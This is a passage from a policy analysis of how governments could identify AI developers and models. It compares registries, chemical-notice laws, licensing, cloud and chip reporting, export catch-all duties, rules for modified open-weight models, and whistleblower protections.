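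Designation becomes very useful again once somebody has found the company. Officials don't need to prove that it crossed a compute threshold or earned enough revenue, and an American company could receive a letter the same day. Designation works best if the company runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company no longer controls the copies once it has published the weights. A letter would then arrive too late to withdraw the model.

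## Registration and notice before a model is released

Registration requires the developer to act first, so it can reach companies that officials have never heard of and couldn't designate. The maker of a new pesticide or industrial chemical has to tell the authorities about it before selling it, whether or not anybody suspects that it is harmful. The duty applies because the product is new, so officials don't have to recognise a danger first, and the law's drafters didn't have to guess what the warning sign would be. The drawbacks are that such a law covers many harmless products and that somebody has to define "new".

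### Hadfield's registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed such a system for AI. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, explains the design in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Before offering one of its most advanced models in the country, a developer would have to tell a national registry:

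- the training compute, the amount of training data and the number of parameters
- what kind of data it used and where the data came from
- which tests it has run on the model's behavior and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks

The model wouldn't have to meet any standard, and the developer wouldn't have to run any particular test. The developer would face penalties only for incomplete or fraudulent disclosures.

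Only the government would see this information. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see a company's commercial details without publishing them. The registry's purpose is to let the state see what companies are building, and other laws could require public disclosure. A company is also more likely to describe a worrying test result frankly if its competitors can't read it. Staff who read every developer's file could notice that one company had found a dangerous ability that the others had never tested for.

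The 2023 proposal set its threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. This threshold was based on the limits of the government's knowledge rather than on evidence of where danger begins. The usual criticism of compute thresholds, that nobody has shown models to become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, therefore largely doesn't apply. But size is also an imperfect measure of what officials don't know, since a small model trained by a new method may be much less familiar to them than another large model trained by an old one. Hadfield expects the threshold to move and accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation.

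### Checks by buyers and the off-switch

Hadfield would require commercial buyers of AI models and services to verify that a model is registered, with penalties for those who fail to do so. Employers already have a similar duty to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and banks have to check that a business is registered before they open an account for it. A developer that stayed off the register would lose customers, even if the registry's staff had never heard of it. Foreign developers would have to register to sell in the country.

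These checks would also let the government quickly stop the use of a model. If one developer reported that its model could help with a serious attack, and a rival's similar model had never had the relevant tests, the registry could suspend the rival's registration. If buyers' software checked the register with every request to the model, it would stop using the model within minutes. The export letter of June 2026 worked only because Anthropic switched off its own models, whereas a suspension could work without the developer's cooperation if its customers obeyed the law. A suspension could also cut off a hospital or a bank without warning, so the law would need to limit the grounds for suspension and guarantee a quick hearing.

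If only the most advanced models have to register, a buyer who finds no registration can't tell whether the developer is breaking the law or is exempt. Employers avoid this problem because they check every new employee, so missing papers are a warning sign. The registry could solve it by giving exempt developers a number too, after a one-page declaration. Even then, a valid number wouldn't prove which model is answering. Hadfield notes elsewhere in the article that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed a model since its evaluation, or which model has received a given request.

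### New chemicals in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before they make or import a new chemical. A chemical is new until EPA adds it to an inventory of chemicals in commerce. The notice gives the chemical's identity, expected volume and uses, along with any test data the company has. EPA can take another 90 days if it needs them. Once production begins, EPA adds the chemical to the inventory, and other companies can make it without sending a notice.

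Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if EPA did nothing before the review period ended. Congress then changed the law so that EPA has to make a finding on every new chemical, such as that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", before production can start. If EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

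A chemical on the inventory can become dangerous when someone puts it to a different use. EPA can therefore issue a "significant new use rule", which requires anyone who plans a use listed in the rule to send a notice 90 days beforehand. When EPA allows a new chemical on a condition, such as that workers wear respirators, its order binds only the company that sent the notice. A significant new use rule can also extend that condition to every later manufacturer, including companies unknown to EPA.

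Companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply for an exemption, and EPA reviews the application in 30 days. If a second company applies for the same chemical, EPA considers the combined volume, so the total from several small producers is unlikely to grow large without EPA noticing.

### Late reviews and old chemicals

EPA has not kept up with its duty to make findings. GAO reported in February 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, counted 446 new chemicals under review in its undated *New Chemicals Analysis*, 409 of them for more than 90 days. The council was still publishing a backlog tracker, *The TSCA Backlog*, in May 2026.

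EPA's management caused some of the delay. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that staff did not have the instructions they needed to decide consistently. But the program handles only about 500 notices and applications a year, a modest workload by the standards of software.

The delays can also make people less safe. GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* warns that the delays could favor existing chemicals over new ones that may be safer. An AI regulator could have the same effect if it delayed a model with better safeguards while customers kept using an older one.

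When EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce and went onto the inventory without review. By 2009 EPA had required tests on only about 200 existing chemicals and had restricted five. A federal court overturned most of EPA's 1989 ban on asbestos, and EPA did not ban the last type still imported until 2024. Congress added deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals in 2016. According to GAO, EPA finished the first step on time for the initial ten chemicals and then missed all but one of the later deadlines.

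An AI registry that opened in 2027 and covered only new models would repeat this mistake by leaving out every open-weight model people had already downloaded.

### No data, no market in Europe

The European Union used to require companies to test new chemicals once volumes reached 10 kilograms a year, but it exempted some 100,000 chemicals that were on the market before September 1981. The European Commission estimated in 2001 that these older chemicals made up more than 99% of the total volume of chemicals on the market. The REACH regulation, in force since 2007, applies the same basic duty to old and new chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids the company to make or sell the chemical without registering it.

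The amount of data rises with the company's tonnage:

| Tonnes a year | Main data added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties and basic tests, such as skin irritation and harm to small water animals |
| 10 | 28-day toxicity studies, tests on fish, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 | 90-day toxicity studies and tests for harm to unborn offspring |
| 1,000 | Studies of reproduction across generations, and cancer studies where other results call for them |

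Companies registered existing chemicals in stages. The largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances were due by 2010, and the smallest volumes by 2018. Companies had registered about 21,500 substances by 2018. The agency has three weeks to check that a new file is complete, and the company can go ahead if it hears no objection.

The agency does not judge the quality of the data during those three weeks. In 2018 it examined 286 files more closely and found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of them. It mostly picks files that look doubtful, so the average file is probably better than those it examined. Still, many companies entered the market with poor data, even though the law's central principle was that they needed data to enter it.

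The American notices contained even less information. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that only about 15% included any health or safety test results, because TSCA did not require companies to run tests before sending a notice. Hadfield's registry might have the same weakness, since a developer that had run no tests could truthfully report "none" and might prefer that to testing. Requiring a few basic tests would help, although the European experience suggests that someone also has to review the results.

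REACH has another gap because it counts each company's tonnage separately. Twenty companies that each import 900 kilograms of a chemical can bring in 18 tonnes without any of them registering it.

### AI filings in Europe, China and New York

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the largest models to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the notice is due within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that providers can know this before training ends. If a company commits enough chips in March for a run that will pass 10^25 FLOP in June, the two weeks start in March. The provider doesn't have to wait for an answer before it releases the model. But a new kind of model below the 10^25 FLOP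 threshold requires no notice unless its capabilities are high enough.

China comes closer to requiring registration simply because a service is new. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rule has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers start-ups as well as large companies. The regulator had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025.

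The requirement is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. A 2024 technical standard requires that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers be acceptable. Hadfield describes this standard as governing the "licensing" of models. The test questions focus on political and other unwanted content, so they would not reliably identify a model that is good at cyberattacks. The rules also exempt organisations that don't offer their models to the public.

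Starting January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or the model changes owner. The company also pays a share of the office's costs, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

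This register lists companies, and the statute does not require it to include anything about their models. The office can require more, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms its power to make rules, so it could ask for something like Hadfield's disclosures. But the duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations, and most of these developers are already well known. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define, so a company could dispute whether the clause covers its model.

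### Notice and license

The important difference between a notice and a license is that a developer who has filed a notice can go ahead if the authority doesn't respond, while one who needs a license can't. In 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act moved from a notice system to something close to licensing.

| System | What the applicant has to wait for |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Nothing |
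| New York filing | Nothing, once it has filed and paid |
| Hadfield's registry | Valid registration, with no test to pass |
| REACH | Three weeks without an objection |
| TSCA before 2016 | 90 days without action by EPA |
| TSCA since 2016 | A finding by EPA |
| Chinese filing | Acceptance by the regulator, in practice |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Government approval |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which independent organisations would test each model and a new Commerce Department regulator would have to approve it before release. They think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does through letters and private agreements. A statute would at least make the procedure public, but the bill is only days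 old and far from becoming law.

A license requirement can stop a dangerous release, which a notice alone can't do, but any delay by the regulator also delays the developer. Epoch AI's forecast implies nearly 60 new notable models above 10^26 FLOP a year between 2027 and 2030, not counting updated versions. If each review takes one team 90 days, a team can finish four a year, so the regulator would need about 14 teams and would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them. With too few teams, it would either build up a backlog like EPA's or approve models without reviewing them properly.

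A false alarm burdens a developer much less under a notice rule than under a licensing rule, so a sensible law could require notices from hundreds of developers and approval for only a few models, chosen partly using information in the notices. *AI Model Registries* (2024) similarly argues for registration as a base for government rules on particular capabilities.

### Paperwork and secrecy

Small developers may reasonably object to more paperwork. Hadfield replies that a company should already know what it trained its model on and what its tests found, so writing this down should not be a major burden and encourages good record-keeping. This is convincing for a company that trains its own large models, but less so for a two-person firm that has fine-tuned somebody else's model and can't find out what data the original developer used. Such a firm should be able to cite the original model's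 registration and describe only its own changes.

Companies may also fear that the registry will leak, since a file describing every leading model would be valuable to foreign spies and competitors. Under New York's law, which offers a partial example, summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must limit access to authorized staff. The opposite complaint is that secrecy leaves outsiders unable to check the regulator. The same 2005 audit found that about 95% of American chemical notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential, which made the notices hard for state officials and the public to use. Publishing the name of every registered model and its developer would reveal few secrets, and buyers would need that information anyway.

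### Models used only inside the company

A duty that starts at release doesn't cover a model that its developer never releases. The EU's AI Act has this gap because Recital 97 excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Hadfield's buyer checks don't cover such a model either, because it has no buyer. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered.

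AI rules could follow the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which requires notice before a chemical is manufactured. It therefore covers chemicals that never leave the factory, with an exception for small quantities used in research. New York's filing duty similarly covers companies that "develop" or "operate" a frontier model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external use, according to Hashim and colleagues.

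A notice sent when training starts can't describe abilities that nobody has measured yet, so it could be short, listing the planned compute and a contact. The developer could then send a full disclosure before the first extensive internal use. This would give the government some warning of a secret model, but only if the developer complied, because nobody outside would be checking.

### An unknown company with customers

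Registration is the first trigger discussed so far that is designed for case B, the capable model from an unknown company, because it requires the company to come forward without first receiving a letter. Which companies and models it covers depends on the threshold. New York's revenue test excludes nearly every obscure company, and a threshold set just above GPT-4 would exclude a model distilled cheaply from a stronger one. China's rule would cover both because it applies to services offered to the public, whatever their size.

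An unknown company may also not know the law. Buyer checks help with this because a start-up that sells its model to banks will soon meet a customer that asks for a registration number, which gives it a strong reason to find out how to get one. The checks do nothing about a company that gives its model away or uses it only internally, and little about one that sells only to private individuals. Cloud and chip suppliers may be the only businesses that know what some of those developers are doing.

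### Many small changes to an open-weight model

Newness is much harder to define in case C, where many people improve an open-weight model in small steps. EPA can compare a chemical's molecular structure with its inventory, but every round of fine-tuning produces a different set of weights. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, most of them variants of others. If developers had to register every variant, the registry would receive thousands of times as many notices as EPA does. If they had to register only large changes, nobody in case C would ever have to register, just as no importer of 900 kilograms of a chemical has to register it under REACH.

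Hadfield writes that open-weight models are currently too small to count as frontier models because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. By training compute, this was already wrong in 2024. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25. Registration would therefore have applied to at least some of the original models that others build on. Notice matters more for open-weight models than for models on a company's own servers, because suspending a registration doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A short waiting period would give officials one chance to act before the weights go online, and the developer could then publish them unless the authority objected.

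A version of the significant new use rule seems more workable for later changes than registering every variant. The registry could publish a list of changes that make a registered model count as new, such as removing its safeguards against helping with biological weapons or training it on restricted data about viruses. Anyone planning such a change would have to give notice, however little compute it took and whoever they were. Most hobbyists would have nothing to file. But officials would have to foresee a dangerous change before they could list it, which is the problem registration was supposed to avoid. An anonymous group could also ignore the list. And if a model became dangerous through many ordinary improvements that weren't on the list, nobody would have to report it.

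## Reaching developers who do not come forward

A regulator may not know about a developer for several reasons, though in each case other people know something about the developer. A start-up may be too new for anyone in government to have heard of it. A foreign company may have no dealings with the regulator's country. A secret project may belong to a company the regulator knows well. Someone who modifies an open-weight model may be one of thousands. A developer may also not realise that the law covers it, and would probably comply if told.

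| Developer | Who else may know | What they are likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| New company | Cloud company, investors, chip seller | Its name and how much computing power it buys |
| Foreign company | Chip exporters, data centres abroad | Where the chips went and who rents them |
| Secret project | Its staff, its electricity supplier | Staff may know nearly everything, the supplier only how much power it uses |
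| One of many modifiers | The website that hosts the model | The modified model, but often not the modifier's real name |
| Company unaware of the law | Customers, cloud company | That it offers a model, but not always how it trained it |

A law can require some of a developer's customers, suppliers and staff to check or report. Hadfield's registry places this duty on customers, but cloud companies, chip sellers and staff can know about a model before anyone can buy it.

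### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them, because they need this for billing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are, and puts these records in the most ready group.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers under a written program, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. They would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*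 notes that the proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce. Later that year, Hyperdimensional's newsletter *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* asked how a cloud company could judge a model's potential capabilities before it was trained.

The proposal then stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a tracker entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. An official notice on govinfo confirms that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the proposal's AI reports, on his first day in office. The customer checks are based on a 2021 order, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The notice doesn't mention revoking that order, so the Commerce Department could probably still finish that part.

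Cloud companies may not be free to report a suspicious customer voluntarily. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 because, they said, existing law prevents the companies from giving customer records to the government. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The bill would not require them to report it.

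Billing records show how much computing power a customer used, but not what the resulting model can do. Software can help identify AI training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Even that accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 large jobs are AI training, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others. It correctly flags 95 training jobs, most of which will be for harmless models, and wrongly flags 495 other jobs.

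A customer can also split its work among several cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to keep a running total of a customer's chip use and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. This would catch a customer who splits a large run into small jobs at one company. A customer who divides the run equally among three companies could still avoid a warning unless the companies pooled their totals. Developers who own their chips don't appear in these records.

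### A reporting line for large clusters

Executive Order 14110 dealt with developers who own their chips by requiring anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. As Ansari records, the threshold was 10^20 operations a second, with network connections of more than 100 gigabits a second. The machines also had to be in a single data centre.

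Such a report could reveal a secret project before it produced a model, but the reporting threshold for clusters was very high. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. At full speed, that many chips reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in under 12 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips was exempt, yet it could reach the same threshold in about 116 days at full speed, or roughly a year at a more realistic pace.

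A lower threshold would cover more developers, but also more weather centres, film studios and banks. Reporting only an owner, an address and a capacity would be a small burden for organisations covered by mistake.

### Tracking chips

Chip registers could help find clusters that nobody reports. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check that nobody has smuggled them to a forbidden country. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

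Under the bill's strictest option, the chip would answer signals sent from known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Ansari cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer questions about his account.

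The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March also allows weaker methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The government would choose among the methods and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

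Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is. A chip that never leaves its approved data centre can still train a model for a customer nobody has checked. The bill also concerns exports, so it would not help find a secret cluster inside the United States.

### What investigators can find now

Researchers can already trace most advanced AI chips to an owner from public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to particular companies. Another 1.1 million are attributed only to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the biggest sites.

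Satellites can find an undeclared data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plants that are unusually large for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures come from one study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and that an owner who deliberately hides a site could conceal 10,000 chips or more.

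These limits are worrying because a developer can already cross a legal threshold with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Running at full speed, 1,000 H100s reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days, or in about a year if they are in use a third of the time. Better algorithms will let smaller clusters produce equally capable models.

### Knowledge, suspicion and the duty to ask

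Export officials have a similar problem with products. They can't list everything that might help a weapons program, because even an ordinary pump can help make nerve gas. Export law therefore includes catch-all duties for unlisted goods. These apply when the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer will use the goods for something dangerous, or when officials say so. The drafters don't have to foresee the product or know the exporter.

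The American end-use rules, in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, require a license even for ordinary goods if the exporter knows they will be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such use. Officials can infer knowledge when an exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

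Under the official guidance, an exporter can normally believe what a customer says. But if there is a "red flag", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers, the exporter must ask questions, and it can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to listen. Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers similar weapons uses, along with military uses in countries under an arms embargo, but it divides responsibilities differently.

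| What the exporter has | United States | EU, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Official notice | License required | License required |
| Knowledge | License required | Must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a license |
| Grounds for suspicion | Must ask further; a high probability counts as knowledge | License required only if the member state's own law says so |
| No warning sign | No general duty to investigate the customer | No general duty under Article 4 |

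The EU's approach to exporters' knowledge seems better suited to small companies, because an exporter who learns something alarming has to report it but doesn't have to make the legal decision alone.

Exporters leave no public record when they quietly turn down a suspicious order, so it is hard to measure how well catch-all duties work. Prosecutions do show how the government proves knowledge. In 2025 the American software company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. This wasn't a pure catch-all case, because the university was on a published list, but the university had bought the tools under another name. Prosecutors relied on messages in which employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary discussed hiding the customer's identity, and the case would have been much harder without them.

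### A knowledge rule for rented computing power

In November 2026 the United States applied this approach to AI data centres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Suppliers must investigate who owns their customers. From 2009 until then, the agency had held that providing computing power remotely fell outside the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein.

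"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at 4,992 each, and they would need 22 weeks at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule adds together linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several of its buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre's customers change. For example, a data centre that bought its chips for local hospitals needs a license once it starts renting them to a Chinese AI company, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license.

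The same rule formally rescinded the unenforced 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

The new rule reaches some foreign developers unknown to American officials, because their suppliers have to look for them. But the duty to report depends on the customer's nationality, so a data centre does not have to report a dangerous model from a start-up in Ohio or France.

### A catch-all clause for AI developers

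A legislature could impose a catch-all duty on developers. It might require any developer to notify the regulator before releasing a model if the developer knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the model could substantially help someone kill many people. The duty would apply regardless of compute, revenue or registration. An unlisted company that distilled its model for $50,000 would be covered as soon as it knew about the danger.

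The law could also list red flags that oblige a developer to test its model or ask a government laboratory to test it. Examples are an alarming result in the company's own tests, training material about dangerous viruses, a teacher model with known dangerous abilities, and a credible warning from an outside researcher. As in the EU, a small company could then report what it had found and let officials decide what to do.

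Export law doesn't transfer neatly to AI, because an exporter usually has one buyer, one product and one suspected use. A general-purpose model may have a million users, and its developer always knows that one of them might misuse it. If that knowledge were enough to trigger the clause, it would cover every model. Drafters would have to tie the knowledge requirement to what the model can do, and require that the model seriously increase the danger compared with what people can already get elsewhere. Experts disagree about how to measure that increase, so a developer could sincerely believe its model fell outside the clause.

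It would also be hard to prove what a developer knew. A company that never tested its model for biological dangers may not know about them. The rule on deliberately avoiding facts helps only if the developer saw some warning, and a two-person company that distilled a programming assistant may have seen none. In a larger company, one engineer may know about a worrying result and another about the training data, but neither may know enough alone. The best evidence will be in private messages, which officials can demand only after they have found the company.

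A catch-all clause would therefore serve mainly to guide developers who know about it and want to obey the law, and to justify punishing others afterwards. It is a poor way to discover a secret project. It still seems worth having, because it places little burden on harmless developers and does not exempt a company that finds something terrible in a small model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

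With open-weight models, the law also has to decide whose model it is after somebody changes it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign is a compute rule:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

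Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use more than about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk in an entire model. The model has 405 billion parameters, so by the usual formula the modifier would need to train on over five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute required.

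If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A modifier who didn't know Llama's figure would therefore face a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, almost four times lower than the threshold for one who did.

The one-third rule sensibly exempts hobbyists from writing documentation for a model they barely changed, but in case C, where many people improve an open-weight model in small steps, it exempts all of them. Suppose twenty groups in turn each add 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training to Llama 3.1. Together they use as much compute as Meta did, but each group adds only 5% of the original amount, so none reaches the one-third threshold. Counting the earlier groups' work as part of the original model would only raise the threshold for the next group.

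Compute is also a bad measure of how dangerous a modification is, since removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. The Commission describes its rule as indicative, so it could treat a dangerous change as significant even if it used little compute. Modifiers could then no longer rely on the compute figure to tell whether their change is significant.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari distinguishes between the original developer, the company that runs a model, its users, and those who fine-tune it or build tools around it. Controls at a cloud company do not reach people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Of the remaining options, a duty on the websites that host modified models would probably be the most useful. These websites could keep contact details for anyone whose modified model passes a certain number of downloads, and send them official warnings. They would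 still have no record of copies that people modify and share privately.

### Training shared by many owners

Developers can also train one model on chips that belong to many people in different places. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari's hardware study. These models are small, but they raise the same legal question that larger ones would, which is who counts as the developer.

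Suppose 40 owners each contribute 3 × 10^24 operations to one model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so California's SB 53 would treat the result as a frontier model. But each owner has used less than a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier developer. If one company organised the project, a court could reasonably decide that it used all 40 contributions. If the owners ran shared software and nobody was in charge, the model might have no frontier developer.

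The EU's definition of a provider works better, because it depends partly on who places the model on the market under their own name. The Commission's guidelines add that when a consortium develops a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. This approach works if someone is named in the release, but an anonymous group that publishes its weights through a file-sharing network has no company name and no coordinator to contact.

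American securities law treats investors who act together to buy a company's shares as one person when determining whether they own more than 5% of a class of shares and must disclose it. An AI law could similarly add up the compute of people who knowingly train a model together. It should exempt very small contributors, because someone who lends a single graphics card can't test the finished model or stop its release. The main organisers would then carry the duties, if officials could identify them.

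Reports by cloud companies have the same problem. *Hyperdimensional* pointed out in 2024 that if the compute threshold for customer checks is published, anyone who wants to avoid the checks knows exactly how to do it, by dividing the training among enough data centres to stay below the threshold. November's rule on linked data centres addresses this only when the sites are networked to work as one, not when a developer rents separately from unconnected companies.

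The available rules are weak for case C. A catch-all duty could bind a contributor who knows that a change makes the model dangerous, but many ordinary improvements may together make it dangerous without any contributor knowing. The original developer, before it releases the weights, is the last party that officials can easily identify and that still controls the whole model.

### Whistleblowers

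Staff can report things that billing records and satellite images do not show, including what a model can do and what the managers knew. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programs as a supplement to physical detection, though they note that smaller sites have fewer employees and so leave fewer traces.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't suit unknown developers well, because they cover only safety staff at frontier developers. They don't cover a programmer at an obscure company whose model was trained with 10^24 operations. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation, but if the company is below every threshold in the AI law, its dangerous model may not break any law.

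A catch-all duty would help here because it would make hiding a known danger illegal, so an employee who reported it could rely on the general protection for whistleblowers. The employee's evidence would also help prove what the company knew.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, protects a wider group. It covers contractors, volunteers and former staff as well as employees, if they learned of the violation through their work. That might include some contributors to an open-weight project. But they too need a violation to report, and many small modifiers have no duties under the Act.

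### How far these duties reach in case B

Regulators' chances of finding the unknown company in case B through these measures depend mostly on how it made its model. If it rented thousands of chips, its cloud company has its name, its payment details and a good estimate of its training compute. The American measures would still not cover it if it were an American start-up, because the 2024 proposal applied to foreign customers, the Cloud Security Act applies to customers linked to adversaries, and November's rule applies to companies from particular countries. To close that gap, the law would have to require cloud companies to report any customer using more than a set amount of computing power, wherever the customer is based.

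If the start-up distilled its model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, its computing bill would be similar to those of thousands of other companies. A reporting threshold low enough to include it would overwhelm the regulator with reports from harmless companies. The company selling access to the stronger model might notice a customer collecting huge numbers of answers, and the law could require it to report this. But if the stronger model is open-weight and runs on the start-up's own machines, nobody outside the start-up would see the answers being collected. Officials would then have to rely on the start-up or one of its employees to tell them.

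## Triggers for change that comes gradually

Even when a regulator knows the developer, it can miss a danger that builds up in small steps. Suppose a law requires new safety tests whenever an update raises a model's score by at least 5 points on some scale of ability. The developer releases an update every two weeks, and each adds half a point. After a year the model has gained 13 points, and the law has never required a test. This can happen without any plan to avoid testing, because developers often improve software through small, frequent updates.

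This trigger fails because it compares each version with the one before it, so the baseline rises with the model. A fixed threshold, such as a score of 150, avoids that mistake, but if a model's score rises gradually and the test can be wrong by 2 or 3 points, nobody can tell on which day it crossed. Any duty that takes months to carry out also starts too late if it begins only at the crossing.

Regulators of banks, factories and rivers have dealt with gradual change for decades. They have measured departures from a trend, increased duties in steps, added up small changes and set decision dates in advance.

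### Departures from a trend

No single loan causes a financial crisis, but a long boom in lending often comes before one. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee created the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up during a boom and can draw on when losses arrive. National authorities start from the credit gap. This is total lending to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the guide is

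buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

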